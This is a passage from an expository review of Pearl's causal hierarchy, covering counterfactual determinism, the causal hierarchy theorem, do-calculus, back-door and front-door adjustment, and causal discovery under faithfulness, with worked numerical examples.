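So far, we have assumed that each patient has a response type before anyone chooses a treatment. Tian and Pearl justify this by treating probability as a measure of ignorance. In a passage that Beckers quotes, they say that U includes a person's physiology, history and state of mind, as well as the time and manner of the exposure, and that together these determine the outcome, so someone who knew every detail would not need probabilities.

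Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez objected in 2012 that such determinism is an odd foundation for a general theory of causality. They and Beckers also criticise Pearl's remark that a response variable may stand either for a unit's identity, such as a person's name, or for the characteristics that affect the outcome. Unlike those characteristics, which are real features that somebody might discover, a name is only a label, and a model that attaches a response type to it may be assigning the patient a property that doesn't exist.

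Beckers argues that the problem would remain even if the world were fundamentally deterministic. Suppose a fundamental state with many possible values fixes an outcome, and a model records only whether the state has one particular value. When it doesn't, the outcome is uncertain. To remove the uncertainty, we would need another exogenous variable for the missing detail. Beckers requires every combination of exogenous values to be meaningful, but when the state does have that particular value, there is no further detail to vary, so some combinations would be impossible. The argument depends on this requirement. Bareinboim and colleagues let exogenous variables depend on each other in any way, so they could give the impossible combinations a probability of zero.

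Beckers proposes that if chance is irreducible, a treated patient's recovery is evidence only about what treatment did for that patient, and doesn't change the patient's chances without treatment. In the 60/40 trial, a patient who recovered after treatment would therefore have had a 60 percent chance of not recovering without it, whereas Pearl's approach allows anything from one third to 1. Under this proposal, the two potential outcomes are independent, so the share of patients helped is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, had already replaced the equations' functions with ones that allow several values for the same inputs.

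Dawid suggested the same independence in his 2000 article attacking counterfactuals, and James Robins and Sander Greenland used it in their reply. In 2025 Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil applied it to Russian roulette with a choice of a six-chamber or seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. The chances of dying are 1/6 and 1/7, so switching guns changes the death rate by only 1/42. But if the two spins are independent, the probability that a player would die with the six-chamber gun and survive with the seven-chamber one is 1/6 × 6/7, or 1/7.

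No experiment can check this independence, and it is only plausible if the model includes every cause of the outcome. Suppose half the patients in the 60/40 trial are robust, with a 90 percent chance of recovery if treated and 70 percent if not, while the others have chances of 30 and 10 percent. The overall rates are still 60 and 40 percent. Within each half, independence implies that treatment helps 27 percent of patients, so it helps 27 percent of patients in the whole trial, not 36 percent. Quoting 36 percent for a real trial assumes that patients don't differ in any way that affects recovery.

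Beckers acknowledges that complete models are hard to find, and expects the proposal to be most useful for systems that people have built. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) applies it to language models, which choose words using random numbers that a computer generates deterministically. Pearl's method would hold those numbers fixed in a counterfactual, but Beckers treats them as an implementation detail and the choice of words as genuinely random.

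### Counterfactuals in quantum mechanics

Quantum experiments challenge the ignorance view. *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti, 2023) describes two distant experimenters who each freely choose a measurement, with no time for a signal to pass between them, and whose results are correlated. A classical model would explain the correlation with a shared exogenous variable, a common cause that makes the two results independent once its value is known. But all such models obey limits on the correlations, known as Bell inequalities, and real experiments violate them. A classical model can therefore reproduce the results only by allowing influences faster than light or by denying that the choices were free.

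Suresh and colleagues replace the equations with a reversible quantum process and the exogenous variables with events that prepare quantum states. Pearl's three steps still work. We update our beliefs about which states were prepared, change the measurements as the question requires, and calculate the probability of each result. But even someone who knew every prepared state could in general calculate only a probability. Assuming there are no hidden variables, there is no fact about what the unperformed measurement would have shown.

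The same background can also lead to different results without any intervention, which is impossible in a classical SCM. We can therefore ask what else would have been different if one experimenter had got another result from the same measurement. The other experimenter's result might well have been different too, even though neither result causes the other. In Pearl's framework, one event can depend counterfactually on another only if it also depends on it causally.

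Suresh and colleagues doubt that a lawyer could have a malpractice suit dismissed as meaningless by quoting the physicist Asher Peres, who wrote that "unperformed experiments have no results". They prove that every classical SCM can be extended to a quantum one that gives the same answers to the original counterfactual questions.

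## Can answers at one level be worked out from the level below?

The barometer's record was consistent with two worlds that give opposite answers about the effect of clamping the needle, and the results of the 60/40 trial were consistent with the treatment helping anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of patients. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states the general rule that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a theorem that supports most, but not quite all, of this rule. They first define what belongs to a level and what it would mean for one level to determine every answer at the next.

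### Three languages

Bareinboim and colleagues treat each level as a formal language. A sentence in any of the three compares sums and products of probabilities, and may join several comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The languages differ only in what they allow inside the brackets of P( ):

- The observational language allows P(Y = y).
- The interventional language also allows potential outcomes under a single intervention, P(Y_x = y).
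- The counterfactual language also allows potential outcomes under several interventions together, P(Y_x = y, …, Z_w = z).

"Treatment and recovery are independent" is an observational sentence, and "three quarters of patients would recover if treated" is an interventional one. "A fifth of patients would recover if treated and not otherwise" requires the counterfactual language.

Each language contains the previous one, but a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee that there is more to express. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with the sizes of infinite sets. There seem to be more fractions than whole numbers, yet mathematicians can pair them off exactly. There are, however, more real numbers than whole numbers.

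Nested counterfactuals are a piece of causal vocabulary that adds nothing. Suppose a drug affects survival partly through blood pressure, M. We might ask whether a patient would survive with the drug if blood pressure had the value it would have had without the drug. The outcome in question is Y_{1, M_0}, with one counterfactual inside another, but the ordinary counterfactual language can already express its probability:

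P(Y_{1, M_0} = y) = the sum over all m of P(Y_{1, m} = y, M_0 = m)

If every counterfactual sentence translated into the interventional language in this way, randomised trials could in principle answer all counterfactual questions.

A level collapses to a lower one if the facts at the lower level determine all the answers at the higher level. More precisely, let M* be the true model of some system. Level j collapses to a lower level i, relative to M*, if every SCM that has the same endogenous variables as M* and agrees with it on all level-i sentences also agrees with it on all level-j sentences. A researcher could then use any such model that fits the level-i facts to answer level-j questions, even if the model got the mechanism wrong.

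### Three models built from two coins

Bareinboim and colleagues adapt an example of Pearl's in which two fair coins, U_1 and U_2, determine whether a patient takes a treatment (X) and recovers (Y). Here are three models of it, with names added for convenience:

No effect: X = U_1, and Y = U_2

Missed benefit: X = 1 if the coins match, otherwise 0; Y = 1 if U_1 = 1, or if X = 1 and U_2 = 1, otherwise 0

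Mixed effect: X = U_1; Y = U_2 if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U_2 if X = 0

The table shows whether each patient takes the treatment, followed by the patient's response type:

| U_1, U_2 | No effect | Missed benefit | Mixed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Untreated, never | Treated, never | Untreated, harmed |
| 0, 1 | Untreated, always | Untreated, helped | Untreated, helped |
| 1, 0 | Treated, never | Untreated, always | Treated, harmed |
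| 1, 1 | Treated, always | Treated, always | Treated, helped |

In every model, half the patients take the treatment and half don't, and in each group half recover and half die. Someone with only these records would find treatment and recovery independent and might conclude that the treatment does nothing. That is correct in the no-effect model, where P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2. But in the missed-benefit model this probability is 3/4, because the treatment would save the patients whose coins show 0 and 1, who never take it.

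A randomised trial would distinguish these two models. It would not distinguish the no-effect model from the mixed-effect one, because in both models half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover. No other experiment on these two variables would distinguish them either, because fixing Y leaves X unchanged in both models.

Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. In both models, the coins must have shown 1 and 0. The probability that this patient would have survived without the treatment is 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the mixed-effect model, so deciding whether the treatment killed the patient requires knowing which model is correct.

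In some models, experimental results do settle every counterfactual question. Suppose a single coin decides who gets the treatment, and Y = X, so that everyone who takes it recovers and everyone else dies. A trial then finds recovery rates of 100 percent with treatment and 0 percent without it, which is possible only if the treatment saves every patient. Ibeling and Icard (2021) point out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the same is true of any fully deterministic model with finitely many variables.

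### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that collapse almost never happens. More formally, the set of SCMs in which any level collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero under a suitable encoding of SCMs.

Lebesgue measure extends the ordinary notions of length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. To apply it, Bareinboim and colleagues treat models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual sentence. Each distinct model then corresponds to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the possible lists form a solid region in a many-dimensional space. The models that collapse take up no volume in this region, just as a line takes up no area on a page. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being one that collapses.

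When a treatment and an outcome each have two possible values and the treatment comes first, seven numbers describe the model. A patient either takes the treatment or doesn't, and has one of four response types, which makes eight combinations whose probabilities must add up to 1. Observation in effect supplies three of the seven numbers, and experiments supply two more. The last two describe how patients' outcomes with and without the treatment are related, one for those who would take it and one for those who wouldn't.

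### How the proof works

One half of the proof shows that the interventional level never collapses to the observational one. If some variable in the true model affects another, we can build a rival model in which a single exogenous variable sets every endogenous variable directly. With the right probabilities, this rival reproduces all the observations but has no arrows. In a rival to the earlier drug model, for example, the equation for survival could give each unit's recorded outcome and leave out the drug. The hospital records would look the same, but ordering everyone to take the drug would leave survival at 44.2 percent, whereas in the original model it would fall to 25 percent. If the true model has no arrows, the rival adds one that can't be detected from the records, as the missed-benefit model does.

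It is harder to show that interventions don't determine counterfactuals, because adding or removing an arrow usually changes the result of some experiment. The method is to find two settings of the exogenous variables that give different values for some potential outcome, and swap those values with a small probability. Ibeling and Icard give a minimal example. Half of a population would recover with or without treatment, and the other half would die either way. Now take a small share ε from each half, and suppose instead that the first share would recover only if treated and the second only if untreated. Half of all patients still recover in either arm of a trial, but the treatment now helps a share ε instead of nobody. The rows for the 60/40 trial in the previous section differ by this same swap.

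The move needs some people in both the "always" and "never" groups, and the reverse move needs some in both the "helped" and "harmed" groups. If nobody survives a disease untreated, the "always" and "harmed" groups are empty, so neither move is possible. The survival rate in the treated arm of a trial is then exactly the share of patients the treatment helps. Collapse depends on exact zeros like these, so the models that collapse take up no volume.

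### Could an experiment confirm a collapse?

Whether a set counts as negligible can depend on the measure used, and some critics object to measure-zero arguments for this reason, as Ibeling and Icard mention. They prove a second version of the theorem based on what data could establish.

Here, a hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of wrongly confirming it never exceeds some fixed limit. If it is true, the chance of confirming it approaches 1 as the sample grows. For example, the hypothesis that treatment and recovery are dependent is verifiable, but the hypothesis that they are independent is not, because any finite sample is also compatible with a dependence too weak to detect.

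Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly had earlier linked verifiability to topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is "open", meaning that if it holds for some set of probabilities, it also holds for all sets of probabilities close enough to them. Ibeling and Icard extend this result to experiments, generously assuming that the researcher has data from every conceivable experiment. They then prove that the cases in which counterfactuals collapse to interventions form a "meager" set, which is too sparse to contain any open hypothesis. So even if a system did collapse, no amount of observation and experiment could verify that it had. Nor could it verify any assumption strong enough to justify all counterfactual inferences from experimental data. This remains true even if the researcher knows the order in which the variables occur.

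This result goes beyond the measure-zero version, but it is still about exact collapse. No trial can verify that untreated survival from a disease is exactly zero, but a large one can verify that it is below one in a thousand. Tian and Pearl's bounds then fix the share of patients helped to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is as useful to a doctor as an exact collapse.

### What the theorem leaves open

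The theorem concerns inference without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Researchers often infer the effects of interventions from observations by assuming part of the causal graph. Describing a system in coarser variables is not enough on its own to allow this inference. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for high-level models of low-level systems.

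It is also unclear how much a result about "almost all models" tells us about the systems people study, because those systems may not follow a smooth distribution over models. By the same standard, almost all models have no missing arrows. A treatment has no effect on anyone only if the shares helped and harmed are both exactly zero, so models of useless treatments take up no volume either. Yet nobody concludes that barometer readings must affect storms slightly. Engineers build switches that are meant to work every time, and some diseases may always be fatal without treatment. Ibeling and Icard note that several authors have made a similar point about other "small" sets of models, and they agree that it is reasonable to ask for a further reason before ruling out such a set. Given the theorem, anyone who claims that a particular system collapses has the burden of proof, but the claim may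 still be reasonable.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures in bits how much the lower level leaves out. In one of its constructions, here with 101 variables, a fair coin sets the first variable and 50 "upper" variables copy it. Each of the other 50 "lower" variables equals 1 exactly when the first variable and all the upper variables with arrows into it equal 1. Without intervention, all 101 variables have the same value, and one sentence describes the data completely. But the data contain no information about which of the 50 × 50 possible arrows from upper to lower variables exist. That leaves 2,500 yes-or-no questions, all of which bear on what interventions would do. Fifty experiments, one for each upper variable, can answer them, because setting an upper variable to 0 forces every lower variable that depends on it to 0.

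Emadi also designs models so that a large counterfactual gap remains after every possible experiment that fixes variables at chosen values. The gap between observations and interventions shrinks to a constant number of bits, regardless of the number of variables, for someone who knows the graph and knows that the exogenous variables are independent and that every combination of values can occur.

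### Counterfactual answers from ordinary data

A level can fail to collapse even though many individual questions at that level have answers from below. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example, though they use it to make a different point. Patients choose between treatment by an AI system and treatment by a human doctor, and three quarters of them choose the AI system. The survival rates are:

| Patients | With the AI system | With the doctor |
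|---|---|---|
| Those who chose each option | 90% | 80% |
| Everyone, if assigned | 89% | 94% |
| Those inclined to choose the AI system, if assigned | 90% | 98% |
| Those inclined to choose the doctor, if assigned | 85% | 80% |

The AI system does better in records of what patients chose, but the doctor does better in a randomised trial. The last two rows show that the best policy is to give patients the option they would not have chosen, with 95 percent survival. Bareinboim and colleagues call these rows "quintessentially layer 3 facts" because they concern how patients would have fared with an option they were not going to take.

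Yet the records and the trial together are enough to calculate them. If everyone had the AI system, 88.75 percent of all patients would survive. The records show that 67.5 percent of all patients choose the AI system and survive. The remaining 21.25 percent must come from the quarter who would choose the doctor, so 85 percent of that quarter (21.25/25) would survive with the AI system. The calculation assumes only that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that the AI system works equally well for the same patients whether they choose it or are assigned to it. The second assumption holds in any SCM. So Pearl's rule, which Bareinboim and colleagues repeat as a corollary of their theorem, is too strong if it covers every question. The theorem guarantees only that some questions at the higher level cannot be answered from the level below.

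### Are there only three levels?

The subtraction works because there are two options. With three, it gives only an average over the patients inclined towards either of the other two. To separate these two groups, a researcher can ask patients what they would choose, record their answers and then assign treatment at random. Yang and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation and use it to divide the space between the second and third levels.

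Level 2.25 covers what researchers can sample by recording each unit's natural choice and then replacing it with a single assigned value for everything the choice affects. At level 2.5, different effects can receive different values. For example, a patient's body-mass index might respond as if the patient were on one diet and their cholesterol as if on another. The probability of necessity and sufficiency requires the joint distribution of one patient's outcome under two treatments, which is beyond both levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), following work by Raghavan and Bareinboim, calls a distribution "realizable" if physical operations could produce samples from it. By that test, the important boundary is within the counterfactual level, between the distributions that can be sampled and those that can't.

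In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) classify interventions by what they act on. A node intervention sets a variable for everything downstream, as the do-operator does. An edge intervention can send a different value along each arrow that leaves the variable, and a path intervention can send a different value along each whole pathway. Each type includes the previous one as a special case. According to *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), if a model's exogenous variables are independent, someone who knows its graph can always calculate the effects of edge interventions from observational data, but not always the effects along particular paths.

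Computer scientists also compare the levels by how hard it is to decide whether any SCM satisfies a given set of statements. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) finds that this problem gets harder at higher levels. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) adds that the languages used to write the statements also differ in which operations they allow on probabilities, so the full classification is a grid with Pearl's three levels along one side.

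The level of a question can change with the choice of variables. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) explains that edge interventions make sense when a treatment has several components that someone could in principle change separately. For example, smoking delivers both nicotine and tar, but a manufacturer could make cigarettes without nicotine. In a model with one variable for smoking, asking what would happen if only the nicotine were removed requires a nested counterfactual. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows how to expand the graph so that each component has its own variable. The same question then becomes an interventional one, which a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could answer.

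## What must be assumed to get from data to a causal conclusion?

Researchers can rarely write down a system's equations, but they may know which variables directly affect which others. A causal graph records this knowledge, and the graph and observational data together are sometimes enough to answer an interventional query exactly.

### Two chains that fit the same data

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables, X, Z and Y. We can think of them as what three people believe about a rumour. In one model the rumour starts with X and travels X → Z → Y. In the other it starts with Y and travels Y → Z → X. It is equally likely to start as "yes" or "no", and each listener gets it wrong one time in ten. (The original example has two error rates, a and b, both set to 0.1 here.)

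Someone who knows only the three people's final beliefs cannot tell the two models apart, because in both models all three people agree 81 percent of the time, X alone disagrees 9 percent of the time, Y alone 9 percent, and Z alone 1 percent.

Now suppose somebody convinces X that the answer is "yes". In the first model, Y ends up believing "yes" if both listeners hear correctly or both get it wrong:

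P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In the second model, Y has made up their mind before X hears anything, so the probability stays at 0.50.

Anyone who knows the right graph can get the right answer from the records without knowing the equations or the error rates. The answer is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.82 if the rumour travels from X to Y, and P(Y = 1) = 0.50 if it travels from Y to X.

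### Why the missing arrows matter most

An arrow from A to B means only that B may depend directly on A. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* explains, the assumptions are in the arrows that the graph leaves out. In the chain X → Z → Y, the missing arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y only through Z. Graphs also use two-headed arrows for hidden confounders, so leaving one out between two variables assumes that they have no unmeasured common cause.

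A graph with few missing arrows is therefore safe but uninformative. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden confounder of both. Suppose X is a treatment and Y is recovery. In both models, half the patients take the treatment, and 25 percent of them recover, compared with 80 percent of the rest. But in the first model all the untreated patients would have recovered with the treatment, while in the second only 25 percent of them would have. If everyone were treated, 62.5 percent would recover in the first model and 25 percent in the second, although the graph and the data are the same.

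If there are no hidden confounders, the graph and the data determine the effect of every intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with causal Bayesian networks, which pair a graph with the probabilities that result from each possible intervention. The pair has to meet three conditions:

- Under any intervention, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (the variables with arrows into it).
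- Once an intervention has fixed a variable's parents, intervening on other variables makes no difference to it.
- A variable responds in the same way whether its parents took their values naturally or somebody set them.

An ordinary Bayesian network has to meet only the first condition, and only for data without interventions. The two chains are equally good Bayesian networks for the rumour data, but at most one is the right causal network. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of one factor, P(v_i | parents of V_i), for each variable. The three conditions let us predict the effect of an intervention by deleting the factors for the variables it sets and keeping the others. For the first chain, this gives P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z | x) P(y | z).

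### Which variables should we adjust for?

Hidden confounders are common, so researchers need a way to tell which of a graph's associations they have to remove. The main tool is d-separation, a rule for reading independences from a graph. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, define a path as blocked by a set of variables S if either of these is true:

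- The path contains a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B) whose middle variable M is in S.
- The path contains a collider (A → M ← B), and neither M nor any descendant of M is in S.

S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The variables are then independent given S in every model with that graph. If S leaves some path open, they are dependent given S in at least one such model.

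The rule for colliders is less intuitive than the rule for chains and forks, because holding a collider constant can create an association rather than remove one. In the earlier example of the fire, separate coins decided whether there was oxygen and whether somebody struck a match. The two are independent, but they become dependent once we learn that nothing is burning, because then, if there is oxygen, nobody can have struck the match.

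The back-door criterion uses d-separation to decide which variables to hold constant. A set Z is suitable for estimating the effect of X on Y if it contains no descendants of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over all z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the drug model, resistance to the disease affects both hypertension and survival, and doctors decide whom to treat by looking at hypertension. The only back-door path runs from the drug to hypertension, back to resistance, and on to survival. Hypertension blocks it, so hospital records that include blood pressure are enough, even though nobody can measure resistance:

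| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.64% | 30.66% |

The formula weights each group by its share of the whole population:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

These are the same answers that the full equations gave. Without the adjustment, the records suggested survival rates of 74 and 32 percent.

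The adjustment works only because the graph has no two-headed arrow between the drug and survival. The previous section described a rival model that fits the same records even though the drug has no effect on anyone. In that model, whatever makes doctors depart from their rule also affects survival, so its graph would need such an arrow. The records cannot rule out the rival model, so someone has to know how the doctors make their decisions.

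The back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing what to hold fixed, but applying it requires a causal graph, so it has the same circularity as Cartwright's definition. This isn't a defect in a method of inference, which starts from assumed causal knowledge and uses it to obtain more.

The formula also requires that every combination it uses occur in the data, a condition statisticians call "positivity". In the drug model, the 1.64 percent comes from patients without hypertension who got the drug because their doctors departed from the rule. If doctors had never made exceptions, the records would contain no such patients, and nobody could calculate the effect of treating everyone. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that results can fail without positivity even when the graph meets every other condition, and that nobody has yet determined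 exactly which positivity conditions are necessary.

### When nobody has measured the confounder

Sometimes no measured variable blocks the back-door path. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely to smoke and to get a lung disease. Suppose also that smoking causes the disease only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking. The graph is smoking → tar → disease, with the gene as a hidden confounder of smoking and disease.

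In these invented figures, half the population smokes, and 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The table shows how many get the disease:

| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 62% | 42% |
| Non-smokers | 38% | 18% |

Overall, 60 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers get the disease, but the gene causes part of this difference. The front-door method finds the effect of smoking in two steps.

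The effect of smoking on tar is easy to find, because no open back-door path connects them. Smoking raises the share of people with tar from 10 to 90 percent. A back-door path through smoking and the gene connects tar and the disease, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. If everyone had tar, 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 38 = 50 percent would get the disease. If nobody had tar, 30 percent would get it.

Putting the steps together, the disease rate would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 percent if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 percent if nobody did. Smoking raises the rate by 16 percentage points instead of the 40 that the raw comparison suggests. The general formula is

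P(y | do(x)) = the sum over all z of P(z | x) × [the sum over all x′ of P(y | z, x′) P(x′)]

The method can remove the influence of a gene nobody has measured only under strong assumptions, which again take the form of missing arrows. If smoke also damaged the lungs in some way that didn't involve tar, the graph would need an arrow from smoking to the disease, and 16 points would be the wrong answer.

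### The do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas both follow from three rules that Pearl published in 1995, known as the do-calculus. Each rule lets us rewrite one probability as another if two sets of variables, Y and Z, are d-separated by X and W in an altered version of the graph:

1. **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if the separation holds after we remove all arrows into X.
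2. **Replacing an action with an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if it holds after we remove all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
3. **Ignoring an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if it holds after we remove all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W.

Any of the sets except Y and Z may be empty. The third rule applies to the barometer. Once we erase the arrow into the reading, no path connects the reading to the storm, so P(storm | do(reading)) = P(storm). The second rule applies to the first rumour chain. Once we erase the arrow out of X, no path connects X to Y, so we expect the same of Y whether we convince X of the rumour or learn that X believes it.

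To derive the adjustment in the drug model, we first split the effect by hypertension:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over all z of P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Giving someone the drug doesn't change whether they had hypertension, so the third rule turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Conditioning on hypertension blocks the only back-door path, so the second rule turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). No "do" remains, so we can calculate everything from the records.

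The rules can also solve problems that defeat intuition. In what Pearl calls the "napkin" graph, W affects Z, Z affects X and X affects Y, with one hidden confounder of W and X and another of W and Y. Neither the back-door nor the front-door method works. Pearl recalls trying every favourite shortcut without success until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus. The solution is to divide one effect of Z by another:

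P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

Adjusting for W gives both parts of the fraction.

The do-calculus is complete for this kind of problem. If the graph and the observational data determine an effect, some sequence of the three rules will produce a formula for it. If no sequence does, two models exist with the same graph and the same data but different effects, as in the treatment example above, so no method can determine the effect from the graph and data alone. Researchers then have to run an experiment, settle for bounds or assume something that the graph does not express, for example that the equations are linear.

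Completeness is relative to a class of problems. The proofs that the do-calculus is complete cover effects within a single population, calculated from observations alone or from observations combined with experiments. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) argues that the calculus is incomplete for a more general problem.

### What counterfactual queries need in addition

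Answering a counterfactual query also requires assuming that the actual and imagined cases share exogenous variables. We make this assumption when we interpret a graph as the graph of an SCM, but not when we interpret it as a causal Bayesian network.

For some counterfactual queries, that is enough. We might ask how patients who took the drug would have fared without it. Doctors look only at hypertension, so among patients with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug would have done as well without it, on average, as those who actually went without. About 73.7 percent of the patients who took it had hypertension, so their survival rate without it would have been

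0.737 × 0.70 + 0.263 × 0.3066 = 0.597

Of these patients, 74.1 percent actually survived. The difference is about 420 of the 2,900 patients, the same net gain calculated from the full equations.

The question from the families of untreated patients who died is harder to answer. The full equations gave a 2.2 percent probability that the drug would have saved such a patient. The graph and the records, including blood pressure, are consistent with any probability from 1.5 to 3.8 percent because, as with the 60/40 trial, they don't fully determine how each patient's two potential outcomes are related.

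Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm that takes a causal graph and the results of experiments, and either returns a formula for a counterfactual query or fails. They prove that when it fails, no other method can calculate the answer from the same information. They also give a complete algorithm for calculating the effects of interventions from observations, and combining the two algorithms shows when a counterfactual query can be answered from observations alone. These guarantees assume that the graph is correct.

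### Can we learn the graph from data?

Causal discovery algorithms are meant to infer the graph from the independences in a dataset. A d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the distribution, but the algorithms also rely on the converse, which is called faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if every independence in it corresponds to a d-separation in the graph, so that none is a coincidence.

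Even then, the data usually narrow the possibilities only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. The two rumour chains belong to one class, along with a third graph in which Z starts the rumour and tells both X and Y. In all three, X and Y are dependent but become independent given Z. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that no statistical test can distinguish the members of a class, even with infinite data.

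Colliders are the exception because observations can determine the direction of their arrows, though only with the help of causal assumptions. If X and Y are independent but both depend on Z, and they become dependent given Z, then X → Z ← Y is the only faithful graph without hidden confounders. Assuming that there are no hidden confounders is demanding. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) considers violations inevitable, since nobody can measure everything. Some algorithms allow for hidden confounders, but they leave more of the graph undetermined.

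Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Suppose each unit of X raises Z by 2, each unit of Z raises Y by 3, and X also lowers Y directly by 6. The total effect of X on Y is 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, so X and Y are uncorrelated. A collider at Z would produce the same pattern, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would output that Y causes Z, when in fact Z causes Y.

The usual defence is that exact cancellation has measure zero, as does the collapse of one level into another. But some systems cancel effects by design, which weakens this defence. A good thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating to offset the weather, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor temperature.

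Near-cancellation is also a problem because a finite sample may not reveal a weak dependence. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) found that such apparent violations were very common in simulations, and that standard algorithms made errors. A more cautious algorithm kept false discoveries close to zero but often left many triples of variables unresolved.

Faithfulness can also be violated without cancellation between paths. If two switches control one light and each is equally likely to be up or down, the light is independent of either switch alone, though the two together determine it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) studies such relationships. According to the paper, they may be rare in nature, but violations due to limited samples can be quite common.

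The special status of faithfulness is also debatable. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) compares faithfulness with a similar assumption about covariances, and constructs a model that satisfies that assumption but not faithfulness. It argues that, without further assumptions, there is no principled reason to prefer one to the other.

Experiments reduce the dependence on such assumptions. In the cancellation example, holding Z fixed and raising X by one unit would lower Y by 6. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that, for a class of linear models, an assumption suited to interventions fails in strictly fewer cases than ordinary faithfulness. That assumption requires only that no single arrow be too weak, so cancellation does not violate it.

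### Acting when several graphs fit

People sometimes have to act before they know which graph is right, but they can still rely on conclusions that hold in every candidate graph. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* considers the same equivalence class as the rumour example and shows that once somebody has set Z, setting X as well never changes Y. An experimenter can therefore skip setting both X and Z without knowing which way the arrows point.

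Other decisions do depend on the graph. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) imagine a rejected mortgage applicant. The data do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest way to win approval under each graph fails if the other is correct, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

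There may be no action that works under every candidate graph. Suppose the applicant can change only their savings, and the lender looks only at debt. If debt determines savings, then saving more won't change the lender's decision. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result, then consider accepting an action that works under most of the candidate graphs.

They tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, one of which was correct. When they required an action to succeed under all 20 graphs, their algorithm found one in 341 cases, and it worked in 251. When they required success under only 16 of the 20, the algorithm recommended an action in 436 cases, but it worked in only 184. The looser rule allowed an action to fail under four graphs, and the correct graph could be one of them.

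Even the strict rule failed in 90 of its 341 cases. The correct graph was always among the candidates, but the algorithm had to estimate the equations from only 128 observations. With real data, a hidden confounder could also make every candidate graph wrong, so an action that works under all of them might still fail.

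## Are interventions and counterfactuals well defined?

Critics of Pearl's framework think some questions about interventions and counterfactuals have no definite answer, even for someone with the right causal graph and unlimited data. Some doubt that a patient who took a drug would have had any definite outcome without it, and others doubt that "setting" a person's weight or race means anything.

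### Deciding without counterfactuals

Nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argues that nobody can check assumptions about such outcomes either, even when the conclusions depend on them. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what a treatment will do.

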